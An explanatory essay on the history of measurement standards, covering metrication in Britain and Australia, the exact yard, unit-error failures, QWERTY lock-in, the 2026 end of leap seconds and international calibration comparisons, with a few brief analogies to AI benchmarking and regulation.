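In 1965 the Federation of British Industries told the government that most of its members wanted to go metric, and more than half of British exports already went to metric countries. The government agreed that each sector should move in turn. In July 1968 the Minister of Technology, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, told Parliament that all sectors should aim for the end of 1975. He also said that the costs "must lie where they fall" and ruled out compensation and compulsory powers (Hansard, 1968), so firms could not rely on that date.

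Progress depended heavily on whether businesses that went metric could lose sales to competitors that had not. British fabric and carpet shops began switching voluntarily in February 1975, according to the final report of the Metrication Board (1980), the government's advisory body. Some shops said they lost sales, and went back to yards or showed both units. A square metre is about 1.2 square yards, so a carpet priced at £5.00 a square yard costs £5.98 a square metre. A shop that still quoted the price per square yard therefore looked cheaper, even when the carpet cost the same.

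Packaged food went much better. The trade agreed on timetables and the government wrote them into law, with dates after which packers or shops could no longer use the old sizes. By early 1980 more than 95% by value of basic foods such as flour, tea and butter came in round metric quantities. In August 1979, when margarine, butter and instant coffee were all changing, the board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, and only 38 were complaints about metrication. A few businesses managed without a law. The main tobacco manufacturers switched together by June 1979, presumably because a handful of companies can coordinate more easily than thousands of shops. The oil industry also recommended changing petrol pumps to litres, because most pumps couldn't show prices above £2 a gallon and converting them to litres was generally cheaper than modifying them to show higher prices.

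In 1977 the board got shops and consumer groups to agree to sell all loose goods in metric by the end of 1981 if the dates were set in law. Ministers sent the orders setting those dates to Parliament in March 1978 and withdrew them in May. The board then asked about a hundred organizations whether they would change voluntarily. None representing retailers, wholesalers, packers or equipment makers would recommend a voluntary change, but every part of the retail trade was willing to accept a compulsory timetable. In November 1979 the government said it had no plans for more compulsory orders, and the board closed the next year.

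Public opinion doesn't fully explain the retreat. In August 1979, 46% of people who knew about the change opposed it and 31% were in favour, but 84% thought they would cope when they had to. The board's terms of reference stopped it from campaigning, and it complained that no government had made a sustained case for metric units either.

### Australia's M-days

Australia started later than Britain but finished sooner. A committee of its Senate unanimously recommended the change in 1968, and Parliament passed the *Metric Conversion Act 1970* with the goal of making the metric system "the sole system of measurement". A Metric Conversion Board asked committees from each industry to plan their own change within about ten years. Many plans included an "M-day", a fixed date for the whole industry to switch.

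Australia's weather bureau gave temperatures only in Celsius from 1 September 1972, because it thought that showing both units would make the new one harder to learn. Road signs followed on 1 July 1974. Workers had already put up covered metric signs beside the old ones, and during that month they uncovered the new signs and removed the old. *And Now for Something Completely Different*, a post by Sven, a supporter of metrication, quotes this account from Kevin Wilks's official history, which adds that the slaughter on the roads predicted by opponents did not occur. The government also issued 2.5 million copies of a pamphlet for drivers, according to Metric Views' *50 years of metric road signs in Australia* (2024).

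Australian shops had the same trouble as British ones. Three states tried voluntary schemes, which failed because shoppers were confused and the shops that changed lost business. Most states then banned imperial units for weighing and measuring goods. The Australian board claimed that resistance disappeared overnight. The board was judging its own work, but New Zealand's retailers also asked for the change to be compulsory, and most of them had abandoned imperial units before the legal deadline.

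| | Stated goal | Timetable | Compulsion in shops | Position in the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More use of metric units | None | None | Board closed, customary units still dominant |
| Britain | Metric as the primary system | End of 1975, not binding | Some packaged goods | Industry and packaged food partly or mostly metric, loose goods and road signs imperial |
| Australia | Metric as the sole system | About ten years, with fixed dates by sector | Goods sold by weight or length, in most states | Over 90% metric, by the board's estimate |

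Compulsion alone doesn't explain why these outcomes differed, since most Australian industries chose their own dates and methods. The UK Metric Association's *Australian experience*, which reprints the Australian board's lessons, credits the firm commitment of federal and state governments and says that quick changes were usually best. Laws then dealt with the sectors where a few holdouts could undercut everyone else.

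Australia also had advantages that Britain couldn't copy. It had introduced decimal money in 1966, so people had just been through a similar change, and all parties backed the plan. Comparisons within one country are better evidence because the public and the politics stay roughly the same. British packaged food and Australian shops both changed smoothly after the law set a date, while voluntary schemes for loose goods failed in both countries.

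### The exact yard

In 1959 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa agreed on an international yard of exactly 0.9144 metre, which makes an inch exactly 25.4 mm, and a pound of exactly 0.45359237 kg. The American and British yards had previously differed by as much as 0.00013 inch, or about 3.6 parts per million. Ending this discrepancy removed one of the strongest reasons for giving up the yard.

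An American laboratory can now check an inch gauge against the same laser standards as a French one, and the conversion adds no uncertainty. A yard and a metre both measure length, so one fixed number links them, as one did Paris and Greenwich time. The United States got most of the scientific value of the metric system, including traceability, without asking anyone to think in metres. The physicist Steven Judge writes in *A co-ordinated measurement system is one of humanity’s greatest achievements* that he buys beer in pints and petrol in litres, a mixture he calls a compromise that has worked well for decades.

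Even a tiny difference between standards can persist when records depend on it. American surveyors kept the foot of 1893, defined as 1200/3937 of a metre, which is about two parts per million longer than the international foot. Over a million feet, or about 305 km, the two differ by 2 feet, enough to put a boundary in the wrong place if someone mixes them up. NIST and the National Geodetic Survey didn't retire the survey foot until the end of 2022, 63 years after the United States adopted the international foot.

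### What two systems still cost

Even an exact conversion works only if someone applies it. After NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998, the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to slow its spinning reaction wheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the push in pound-force seconds, but the navigators expected newton-seconds, as the project's specifications required. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so they underestimated every push by that factor. The spacecraft also needed these firings 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, because its single solar panel made it lopsided.

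The errors added up over nine months. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gives 226 km as the planned height of the spacecraft's first closest approach to Mars. In the final week the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival they were as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could not survive below 80 km. Engineers later corrected the data and calculated a height of 57 km. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft on 23 September 1999.

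The investigators named the unit error as the root cause but also listed eight contributing causes. Staff had noticed discrepancies in the navigation data for months but reported them only informally. The team also did not carry out a fifth course correction that could have raised the spacecraft's approach. Better checks would probably have saved the mission, but this error wouldn't have happened if everyone on the project had worked in one system. A written rule to use metric units wasn't enough while pound-force was still in everyday use.

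The routine costs of running two systems are less dramatic but probably larger in total. In Britain, the president of the Institute of Purchasing and Supply estimated that makers and stockists of fasteners alone had £40 million tied up in duplicate stocks.

### The argument over keyboards

Most economists learned about lock-in from the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY became the standard by accident and stayed because typists' skills had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and typists found it hard to unlearn the layout. By the 1890s a manufacturer could easily change its keys to suit the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". His evidence that a better one existed included US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which found that retraining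 typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) is a shorter version of the case. In a Navy experiment, typists gained 75% in speed on Dvorak's keyboard and a second group gained 28% on QWERTY, but the experimenters measured the two gains differently. They compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard, and according to a later researcher he ran the experiment himself.

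Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government in the 1950s. His ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. After that they improved more slowly than a matched group that trained on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why any employer would refuse an investment that paid for itself in ten days. One reason, given in David's paper, is that an employer who pays for training loses the benefit when the typist changes jobs. But this doesn't explain why so few people have changed since computers made it possible to switch keyboards at almost no cost beyond retraining.

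The original layout may also have been a good design. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, studied the early machines, whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck two neighbouring arms in quick succession. Using the text of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, Kay found that such pairs would come up on an 1896 Remington about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 27 words with Dvorak's layout and every 14 words with an alphabetical one. Later machines didn't have this problem, but the layout stayed, which supports half of David's argument. The other half requires a keyboard that was enough of an improvement to justify the cost of switching, and the best evidence is that Dvorak's wasn't. David later accepted that the harm from lock-in is difficult to judge, because doing so means comparing what happened with what might have happened.

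Units of measurement fit the theory of lock-in better than keyboards do. A typist benefits from a faster keyboard whatever other typists use, but a shop that sells by the metre can't make its competitors do the same. British retailers refused to switch individually but agreed to switch together, as people caught in lock-in would. But they weren't enthusiastic and saw no commercial advantage in metric units, so their answer shows only that they needed coordination to switch.

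It is harder to establish whether the change was worth making. The Metrication Board surveyed more than 800 British firms, and its early results suggested that a firm could recover its capital costs in less than two years. As Liebowitz and Margolis asked about the keyboard, why didn't firms hurry to switch if they could earn such a return? Perhaps they couldn't earn it until their suppliers changed, as engineering firms told the board. The board also admitted that no country had managed to calculate the full cost of going metric.

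The gain from switching may have been too small for the United States, which had a large home market and exact conversions between the two systems. If the yearly saving in the example above were 3 instead of 5, it would be worth 75 against a cost of 100, and firms would be right to keep using inches even if they could all change on the same day.

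## The leap second, from 1972 to 2026

Americans can keep the yard with little harm to science because a yard is always exactly 0.9144 metre. But no fixed number links atomic time to the time given by the Earth's rotation, because the Earth turns unevenly. From 1972, timekeepers kept the two close by occasionally adding an extra second, called a leap second, to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time in most countries. When computers became the main users of precise time, the extra seconds began to cause failures. Governments argued for about a quarter of a century over whether to stop adding them, and on 15 October 2026 the members of the Metre Convention voted to stop.

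### Atomic time and the turning Earth

An atomic clock counts the oscillations of microwaves tuned to caesium atoms, and its rate is practically the same every day. The BIPM averages several hundred such clocks around the world to produce International Atomic Time. The other kind of time, UT1, measures how far the Earth has turned. It is the modern form of the mean solar time at Greenwich that the 1884 conference recommended.

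A day of atomic time has exactly 86,400 seconds, and the Earth usually takes slightly longer to turn. Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026) gives the average solar day of the last 20 years as 24 hours and about 0.6 milliseconds. At that rate, the Earth falls a full second behind atomic time in about 1,670 days, or four and a half years. At 2 milliseconds a day, it takes 500 days. Atomic and solar time would therefore drift apart even if the Earth kept its present speed. Tides also slow the Earth, lengthening the day by about 2.3 milliseconds per century, according to Dickinson's *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'* (2026).

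### How the atomic second got its length

By the 1950s astronomers knew that the Earth's rotation was irregular, so they based the second on the Earth's motion around the Sun instead. In 1960 the CGPM defined it as 1/31,556,925.9747 of the year 1900, a figure taken from Simon Newcomb's tables of the Sun's motion. This "ephemeris second" was steady, but checking a clock against it took years of observing the sky.

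Louis Essen and Jack Parry built the first practical caesium clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1955. Over the next three years they worked with William Markowitz and Glenn Hall of the US Naval Observatory, who determined ephemeris time by photographing the Moon against the stars. Both laboratories received the same radio time signals, which let them compare the caesium clock with ephemeris time. They measured 9,192,631,770 caesium cycles in an ephemeris second, with an uncertainty of 20 cycles.

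In 1967 the CGPM made that number the definition of the second. An error of 20 cycles is about two parts in a billion, or 0.07 seconds a year, so no ordinary user could notice the change. The French had kept their metre bar and insulin laboratories had kept the size of their unit for the same reason.

The atomic second was matched to Newcomb's second, which was based on observations from about 1750 to 1892 and so suited the length of the day in about 1820. By 1972 the day was roughly 3 milliseconds longer than 86,400 atomic seconds, so atomic clocks were gaining about a second a year on the Earth's rotation. A longer atomic second would have reduced the drift for a while, but it would have changed every measurement of frequency, and the Earth's rotation would have drifted away from it too.

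The CGPM may soon redefine the second again. The BIPM's *Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures (27th meeting)* (2022) record that optical clocks had become up to 100 times more accurate than the best caesium clocks, and that the conference aimed to adopt the new definition in 2030. Physicists would again measure the new frequency against the old second before fixing its value.

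### The rule of 1972

During the 1960s, radio stations that broadcast the time kept in step with the Earth's rotation by running their atomic clocks slightly slow and making jumps of a fraction of a second. This was awkward for anyone who used the signals to measure frequency, because the broadcast second kept changing length.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio, agreed that from 1 January 1972 UTC would run at exactly the atomic rate and differ from atomic time by a whole number of seconds, initially ten. Whenever UTC was about to differ from UT1 by more than 0.9 seconds, timekeepers would insert or remove one second, normally at the end of June or December. A clock showing an inserted second reads 23:59:60.

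The rule served navigators, who needed to know the Earth's rotation to find their longitude from the stars. A point on the equator moves about 465 metres in a second, so a navigator who used UTC in place of UT1 would be wrong by at most about 420 metres, which hardly mattered with a sextant.

| Years | Leap seconds added |
|---|---|
| 1972–1979 | 9 |
| 1980–1989 | 6 |
| 1990–1999 | 7 |
| 2000–2009 | 2 |
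| 2010–2019 | 3 |
| 2020–2026 | 0 |

These 27 leap seconds, added to an initial difference of 10 seconds, have put UTC 37 seconds behind atomic time. They come at irregular intervals because the Earth's rotation rate varies over decades as well as slowing in the long run. The service that monitors the rotation can announce a leap second only about six months ahead.

### When computers became the main users

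Adam Dunford, who looks after New Zealand's atomic clocks, says in *Tik tock* (Almeida, 2026) that most software assumes a minute has 60 seconds. He also says there is no universal method for inserting a 61st. Leap years cause less trouble because they follow a rule that programmers can write into software in advance.

Many computers handle a leap second by setting the clock back and repeating 23:59:59. Suppose a server receives a request at 23:59:59.9 and answers it 0.2 seconds later. The correct time is then 23:59:60.1, but the computer's clock reads 23:59:59.1, so the program calculates that the answer took

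$$59.1 - 59.9 = -0.8 \text{ seconds}$$

Something like this happened at the end of 2016 to Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites. One of its programs measured how quickly other servers replied, got a negative number, and crashed because a later step accepted only positive ones. The leap second of June 2012 did more damage. It set off a fault in the Linux operating system that kept many servers' processors fully busy, and LinkedIn, Reddit and the airline Qantas had problems.

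Timekeepers added no leap seconds between the end of 1998 and the end of 2005, while companies were building much of the commercial internet, so many programmers had probably never had to deal with one. The evidence of harm is fairly limited, though. Campaigners keep citing the same few failures, most of which lasted hours, and nobody seems to have estimated the total cost. Engineers also fixed the faults they found, but these private fixes threatened UTC more than the outages did.

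### Private fixes and a public standard

In 2008, Google's engineers decided to keep leap seconds from their computers by "smearing" them, which means slowing the clocks slightly until they had absorbed the extra second. Google later settled on a 24-hour smear from noon to noon, which makes each second about 12 microseconds longer. Meta smeared over about 17 hours, beginning at midnight.

Clocks using the two methods differ from each other as well as from UTC. Just after the leap second, a Google clock would be half a second ahead of UTC and a Meta clock a full second ahead. Neither error matters to someone reading email, but European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC, and half a second is 5,000 times that.

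Satellite navigation systems had already adopted different time scales. The American GPS has omitted leap seconds since 1980, so its internal time is now 18 seconds ahead of UTC. China's BeiDou started from UTC in 2006, also without leap seconds, and is 4 seconds ahead. Russia's GLONASS follows UTC, including its leap seconds. Each system broadcasts its offset, but an engineer who combines signals from several systems has to apply the right offset to each.

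Some opponents of change took this as a reason to leave UTC alone, since anyone who wanted uninterrupted time could already use GPS time. In Prothom Alo's *Global timekeepers vote to scrap leap second by 2035*, NIST physicist Judah Levine argued that UTC is worth protecting because a worldwide community runs it, whereas the US military runs GPS.

The CGPM made a similar argument in 2022. It noted that network and satellite operators' methods for handling leap seconds followed no agreed standard, and that the resulting confusion threatened both UTC's position as the only reference time scale and the role of national laboratories as the source of traceability. A smeared clock can be traceable to UTC only if its owner records exactly how it was smeared. An AI benchmark can similarly stop working as a common reference if each company changes the prompts or grading to suit its own systems and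 still reports a score under the benchmark's name.

### The stall at the International Telecommunication Union

The leap second rule was part of an ITU recommendation on radio time signals, so reformers began by trying to change it through the ITU, which opened a formal study of UTC's future in 2000. A few years later the United States proposed ending leap seconds after 2007 and adding a leap hour when one became necessary, which would take centuries. The leap hour was meant partly to accommodate countries whose laws tied civil time to the Sun.

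At an ITU assembly in January 2012, delegates could not agree on whether to end leap seconds. The United States, France and Japan were among those that wanted to end them, while Britain, China and Canada wanted to keep them. The assembly passed the question to the World Radiocommunication Conference of 2015, which asked for more study and postponed the decision until 2023.

The technical objections came mostly from people whose equipment relied on the 0.9-second limit. Astronomers would have to find and change telescope software that treated UTC as the Earth's rotation angle, and Russia would have to alter GLONASS. The work was real, but a long notice period could reduce it, because owners could make the changes when they were replacing their systems anyway.

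The legal objection to dropping leap seconds did not apply everywhere. The ITU notes in its Resolution 655 that UTC is the legal basis for timekeeping in many countries, and those countries would not have needed to change their laws. British law, however, still names Greenwich mean time. Its difference from UTC had always been too small to matter in court, but without leap seconds it would grow without a fixed limit. Some specialists suggested giving UTC a new name if leap seconds ended, to warn users that its meaning had changed. Electrical scientists had similarly distinguished the "ohm" from the "international ohm" in 1908.

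Britain and China also had cultural reasons for keeping the leap second. David Willetts, a British minister, argued in 2014 that without leap seconds people would eventually lose the link between the clock and their experience of day and night. Some Chinese scholars valued the link with astronomical time as part of their country's tradition. The drift would take a very long time to become noticeable. Dickinson points out that sundials already disagree with clocks by nearly 17 minutes at some times of year, and that daylight saving time moves clocks by a whole hour. But Willetts objected to giving up the principle that noon follows the Sun, and that objection applies however small the drift is.

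The ITU was also a poor place to settle the matter. Its radio conferences usually work by consensus, so a few determined countries could block a change, and most delegates had come to negotiate radio frequencies.

### The decision moves to the CGPM

The CGPM already defined the second, and the BIPM calculated UTC. In 2018 the CGPM declared UTC the only time scale it recommended as an international reference and asked the organizations involved to work together on the limit. The BIPM and the ITU then signed an agreement to cooperate. This brought in the national measurement institutes, which run the clocks behind UTC and had heard the complaints first-hand. The CGPM could also pass a resolution by majority vote.

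In 2022 four of the largest users, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, campaigned publicly with NIST to end leap seconds, according to The Independent's *Leap second to be finally scrapped after decades of disruption*. Meta's engineers wrote that adding more of them "does more harm than good". These companies had helped create the confusion with the private fixes they made to protect their own services.

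On 18 November 2022 the CGPM decided to raise the limit "in, or before, 2035", according to the BIPM's English text of *Resolution 4*. Press reports at the time said that Russia voted against and Belarus abstained. The delegates asked the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, to propose a new limit that would keep UTC uninterrupted for at least a century, and to draft a resolution for the next conference in 2026.

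The ITU's 2023 conference endorsed the plan the CGPM had already adopted, suggested a limit above 100 seconds on the difference between UT1 and UTC, and gave radio stations until 2040 to update their signals. Many stations broadcast this difference in a code that can't express more than 0.9 seconds.

### The risk of a negative leap second

Gometz (2026) explains in *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second* that the Earth began to speed up in 2016, so timekeepers have added no leap seconds since. If the Earth keeps gaining on atomic clocks, timekeepers would have to remove a second for the first time. Clocks would jump from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00, and a task scheduled for 23:59:59 might never run.

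The 1972 rule has always allowed a second to be removed, but nobody has ever done it, so Dunford has little confidence that computers would handle it smoothly. A real leap second exposed the faults behind the 2012 failures, but code for removing a second has never had such a test.

Patrizia Tavella, who directs the BIPM's time department, told Gometz that waiting until 2035 carried an estimated 30% risk of a negative leap second. When her department asked users whether they could accept that, they replied that even 10% was too much. The estimate comes from a statistical model of the Earth's rotation, which is hard to predict years ahead, so 30% is probably rough, though the exact figure seems to have mattered little given the users' answer.

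CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026), the minutes of its March meeting, gives this risk as the reason for bringing the date forward from 2035 to 20 May 2027. The CGPM had mentioned the possibility in 2022, so the minutes can't be quite right that it was discovered after the ITU's decision in 2023. The later change was probably in the estimate of how likely it was.

### The vote at Versailles

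The CGPM, meeting at Versailles, adopted continuous UTC on 15 October 2026, with effect from 20 May 2027, the anniversary of the Metre Convention, as Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) reports. The BIPM publishes the decision as Resolution 4. It began as Draft Resolution C, "On the technical actions needed to ensure the continuity of UTC", which set the date and a limit of 3,600 seconds. The leap second of 31 December 2016 will therefore almost certainly remain the last.

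A simple calculation shows how long the new limit should last. If the day is now 0.6 milliseconds too long and lengthens by 2.3 milliseconds per century, the difference in seconds after *T* centuries is

$$D = 36{,}525 \times \left(0.0006\,T + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0023\,T^2\right) \approx 22T + 42T^2$$

| Limit | Years until the difference reaches it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | about 4 |
| 60 seconds | about 95 |
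| 100 seconds | about 130 |
| 3,600 seconds | about 900 |

Ancient eclipse records suggest that the day has lengthened more slowly, by about 1.8 milliseconds per century. At that rate, the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation would take about 1,000 years to reach an hour. Estimates for shorter periods are less certain, because the Earth's rotation speed can drift for decades. Even so, the ITU's 100-second limit would probably have met the CGPM's request for a century without interruptions, and a one-hour limit would last many times longer than that.

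Some users will still have to account for the Earth's rotation. Radio stations can keep sending the fractional part of the difference between UT1 and UTC in the old code, and the CIPM expects them to send the whole seconds by other means. David Herald of the International Occultation Timing Association told Dickinson that uniform time would let astronomers reliably predict events such as those involving Jupiter's moons years ahead. For a solar eclipse, where the observer's position on the Earth matters, they would need the same correction for rotation as before.

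Rob Seaman of the University of Arizona has long argued that people will always need solar time. In *CCTF reported to CIPM last month and it's interesting!*, Seaman (2025) hoped that the funding and motivation to maintain UT1 would last. His concern is reasonable because satellites and telescopes will need UT1 even more once UTC stops approximating it. But the satellite operators who depend on UT1 are well placed to pay for it.

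### What ended the stall

The proposal had hardly changed since the United States offered the ITU a leap hour some twenty years earlier, so improvements to it can't explain why it passed in 2026.

Moving the decision to the CGPM probably helped most at the start, because it removed the veto that a few countries had in practice. In 2022 the delegates agreed to raise the limit by 2035, but they left out the new value, which had caused much of the argument. The ITU had set dates only for further discussion, so leap seconds continued by default. After 2022, the limit would rise unless governments reversed their decision, which gave opponents more reason to negotiate the details.

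The prospect of a negative leap second then made delay dangerous. Before that, a government that wanted more time only had to accept a leap second every few years, which was a known nuisance, and after 2016 there were none. By 2026, waiting meant running a substantial risk of a negative leap second, which no one had tested. It's hard to separate these causes with a single case, and computers had also become far more important since the American proposal. But the danger explains the change from 2035 to 2027 quite directly, because the CIPM gave it as the reason.

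Setting the limit at an hour let governments avoid deciding whether civil time should follow the Sun. People living centuries from now could insert a leap hour, or each country could change its time zone, as many do twice a year for daylight saving. Governments could leave this to them because the difference between civil and solar time grows by only about a minute in the first century. A regulator who set a very generous limit on an AI system's capabilities might postpone the argument by only a few months, because AI systems improve much faster than the Earth slows down.

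## Mutual recognition among national measurement laboratories since 1999

Two countries can use the same second and the same metre and still have no reason to trust each other's measurements. A laboratory may have a faulty instrument or understate its uncertainty, and a customer abroad can't tell this from the certificate. In October 1999 the directors of national metrology institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to deal with this. They agreed to measure the same objects, publish how far their results differed, and accept one another's calibration certificates on that evidence. (A calibration compares an instrument with a more accurate standard and records its error.)

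### "Traceable to NIST"

By the early 1980s, many American regulators accepted an instrument only if its calibration was traceable to NIST. A foreign manufacturer had to go through NIST even if its own country's institute could do the calibration. Manufacturers spent extra time and money as a result, and NIST had more and more work to do for foreign customers, as Henson (2015) explains in *The CIPM MRA*, a history by a BIPM official.

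The institutes of the large trading nations made separate deals with NIST, often after comparing standards with it. NIST then explained the results to regulators, who could accept the foreign calibration if they chose. This worked for a few countries but would not have worked for all. A deal between every pair of the 38 countries of 1999 would have required 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 agreements, and small countries would have struggled to get anyone's attention.

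The CIPM noticed the trend in 1983 but hesitated to intervene in dealings between pairs of countries. Two other groups then asked for something similar. Accreditation bodies, which check the competence of commercial laboratories, wanted a database showing which national institutes they could rely on. Regional groups of institutes were running their own comparisons, with no agreed way to link the results to those from other regions. Falling tariffs also made technical obstacles to trade matter more. The CGPM (1999) cited the growing need to show that trade-related measurements and test results were equivalent.

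The CGPM adopted the principles in 1995, and drafting took another four years. Many institutes had never routinely let foreign colleagues review their work, and they took time to accept the idea.

The directors signed the arrangement for their institutes, with their governments' approval. Its text, published in the CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003), states that it is not a diplomatic treaty and creates no obligations in national or international law. An institute can leave with six months' notice. These terms probably made the arrangement easier to sign, as the right to leave had done for the Metre Convention in 1875.

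### The parts of the arrangement

The evidence comes mainly from key comparisons. A committee of specialists picks a measurement that tests the main techniques in its field, and one institute, the pilot, organizes the comparison. The pilot often sends a single object, such as a resistor, to each participant in turn, and the full circuit should take no more than 18 months. Under the rules in the BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), each participant uses its own method, as laboratories did with Dale's insulin powder, and the pilot leaves out any result that arrives without a stated uncertainty.

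The pilot laboratory calculates a reference value from the results. Each institute's degree of equivalence consists of the difference between its result and that value, and the uncertainty of the difference. The CIPM describes the reference value as a close approximation to the true value in SI units, but not necessarily the best one. If all the laboratories made the same mistake, their results would therefore still look equivalent.

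Only the most experienced institutes take part in the worldwide comparisons. Others join regional ones, which are linked to the worldwide result through institutes that take part in both. Suppose one of these linking institutes measured 0.01 above the worldwide reference value, and a second institute measured 0.03 higher than the first in the regional comparison. The second institute is then 0.04 above the worldwide reference, with some added uncertainty from the link.

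Customers mostly want to know what an institute can do for them, so each institute also publishes claims about its capabilities. An institute might claim to calibrate resistors between 1 and 100 ohms with an uncertainty of one part in a million. Experts from its own region review the claim, and then other regions can review it too. A region loses its right to review a claim if it doesn't ask in time, but a single vote against a revised claim blocks it. The BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) restricts claims to services that ordinary customers can buy, so an institute can't advertise an exceptional result that it achieves only for a few researchers.

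Each institute also needs a quality system, meaning documented procedures and regular checks on its work, and its peers review that system. A comparison shows that a laboratory got the right answer once, probably when its staff were being especially careful. The quality system gives customers some reason to expect the right answer in routine work too.

The BIPM publishes the comparisons and claims in a free database, which answers the accreditation bodies' request.

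### Three laboratories and one resistor

The numbers in this example are invented and much cruder than real ones. Laboratories A, B and C measure the same 100-ohm resistor, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 ohms. *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002) recommends using a weighted mean as the reference value, with each result weighted by the inverse square of its uncertainty. The uncertainties are equal here, so the reference value is the plain average, 100.023 ohms.

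The uncertainty of the average is 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115. Each laboratory's own result helped to set the average and pulled it closer, so the uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the laboratory's own:

$$u(d) = \sqrt{0.02^2 - 0.0115^2} \approx 0.0163$$

Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.033, which covers about 95% of cases if the laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly.

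| Laboratory | Result (ohms) | Difference from reference | Expanded uncertainty | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.00 | −0.023 | 0.033 | Yes |
| B | 100.01 | −0.013 | 0.033 | Yes |
| C | 100.06 | +0.037 | 0.033 | No |

C is outside its range. But Bich and colleagues start with a chi-squared test, which checks whether the results as a set scatter more than their uncertainties can explain:

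$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.023^2 + 0.013^2 + 0.037^2}{0.02^2} \approx 5.2$$

For three results the limit is 6.0, so the set passes. (If it had failed and nobody could correct the outlier, Bich and colleagues would have based the reference on the median, which one bad result hardly moves.)

The set can pass while C fails because a few good results can offset a bad one in the overall test. However, checking each laboratory separately makes it more likely that one will fail by chance. Even if ten laboratories all state their uncertainties correctly, the probability that at least one falls outside its range is more than one in three, so C may have been unlucky.

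Toman and Elster (2013), in *Critical Assessment of Current Practice in the Analysis of Key Comparison Data*, propose comparing the laboratories in pairs instead and accepting the claims of the largest group in which every pair agrees. In the example, two results should differ by no more than 2 × √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.057. A and B differ by 0.01, and B and C by 0.05, so both pairs agree. A and C differ by 0.06, so they don't agree. The two largest groups are therefore A with B and B with C, and there is no way to choose between them from the numbers alone. With more participants, one group would usually be larger.

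### What happens to the outlier

Before circulating the results, the pilot asks C to check for arithmetic or copying errors. It doesn't tell C the size or direction of the discrepancy, so C can't look for a correction that would remove it. If C finds no error, its result stands.

Bich and colleagues proposed letting laboratories with outlying results withdraw before the other participants saw the results. The 2021 rules allow this only if the cause lies outside the laboratory, for example if the resistor changed in transit. Allowing withdrawals for other reasons would make the institutes look more consistent in the published record than they are.

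C can ask for another comparison with one of the participants, but this counts as a new comparison and doesn't erase the old one. If the result conflicts with C's published claims, C can raise its stated uncertainty, remove the cause within six months, or withdraw the claims. In the example, raising the standard uncertainty from 0.02 to about 0.024 would be enough. C's regional organization has 90 days to send the specialist committee a written plan. If the plan hasn't worked within six months, the BIPM hides the claims from the public database. It deletes them if C hasn't had them reinstated within five years.

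The penalty is mild. Nobody fines C or closes it, and it can keep selling calibrations as long as it promises less accuracy. AI testers could easily copy the blind check. If an institute reported an odd score, the organizer could ask it to recheck its prompts and tools without saying whether the score was too high or too low.

### The arrangement today

At the end of 2025 the Metre Convention had 64 member states and 36 associates, according to the BIPM's report on that year. Associates are countries and economies that take part for a smaller fee without being full members. The CGPM created this status in 1999 so that the mutual recognition arrangement would not become a barrier to trade. The arrangement covered 258 institutes, and its database held 2,010 comparisons and 26,157 capability claims.

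Henson counted 1,319 comparisons and almost 24,000 claims in April 2015. The number of comparisons has therefore grown by about half in just over ten years, and the number of claims by less than a tenth. The slower growth in claims was probably partly deliberate. The CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) asked institutes to write fewer, broader claims and not to treat the number of claims as a sign of success.

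### The kilogram after 2019

The kilogram has been a hard test of the system. In 2017, specialists reviewed the eight measurements of the Planck constant behind the 2019 redefinition and found differences as large as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). They went ahead with the new definition but asked institutes to use an agreed "consensus value" for the time being and to compare their experiments every few years.

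Most of the difficulty since then has come from two of the most precise experiments. Canada's NRC uses a Kibble balance, and Germany's PTB calculates the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the number of atoms in it. The table shows how far each was from the BIPM's mass scale, in micrograms per kilogram.

| Comparison | Canada | Germany | Gap | Gap in standard uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
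| 2019 | −3.4 | −39.9 | 36.5 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | +3.8 | −46.3 | 50.1 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | +9.5 | −18.5 | 28.0 | 1.5 |

Together, the nine results from 2021 pass the chi-squared test, at about 8.9 against a limit of 15.5, although the Canadian and German results were each outside their own range. The other seven results were less precise or close to the average, so they diluted the disagreement in the combined test.

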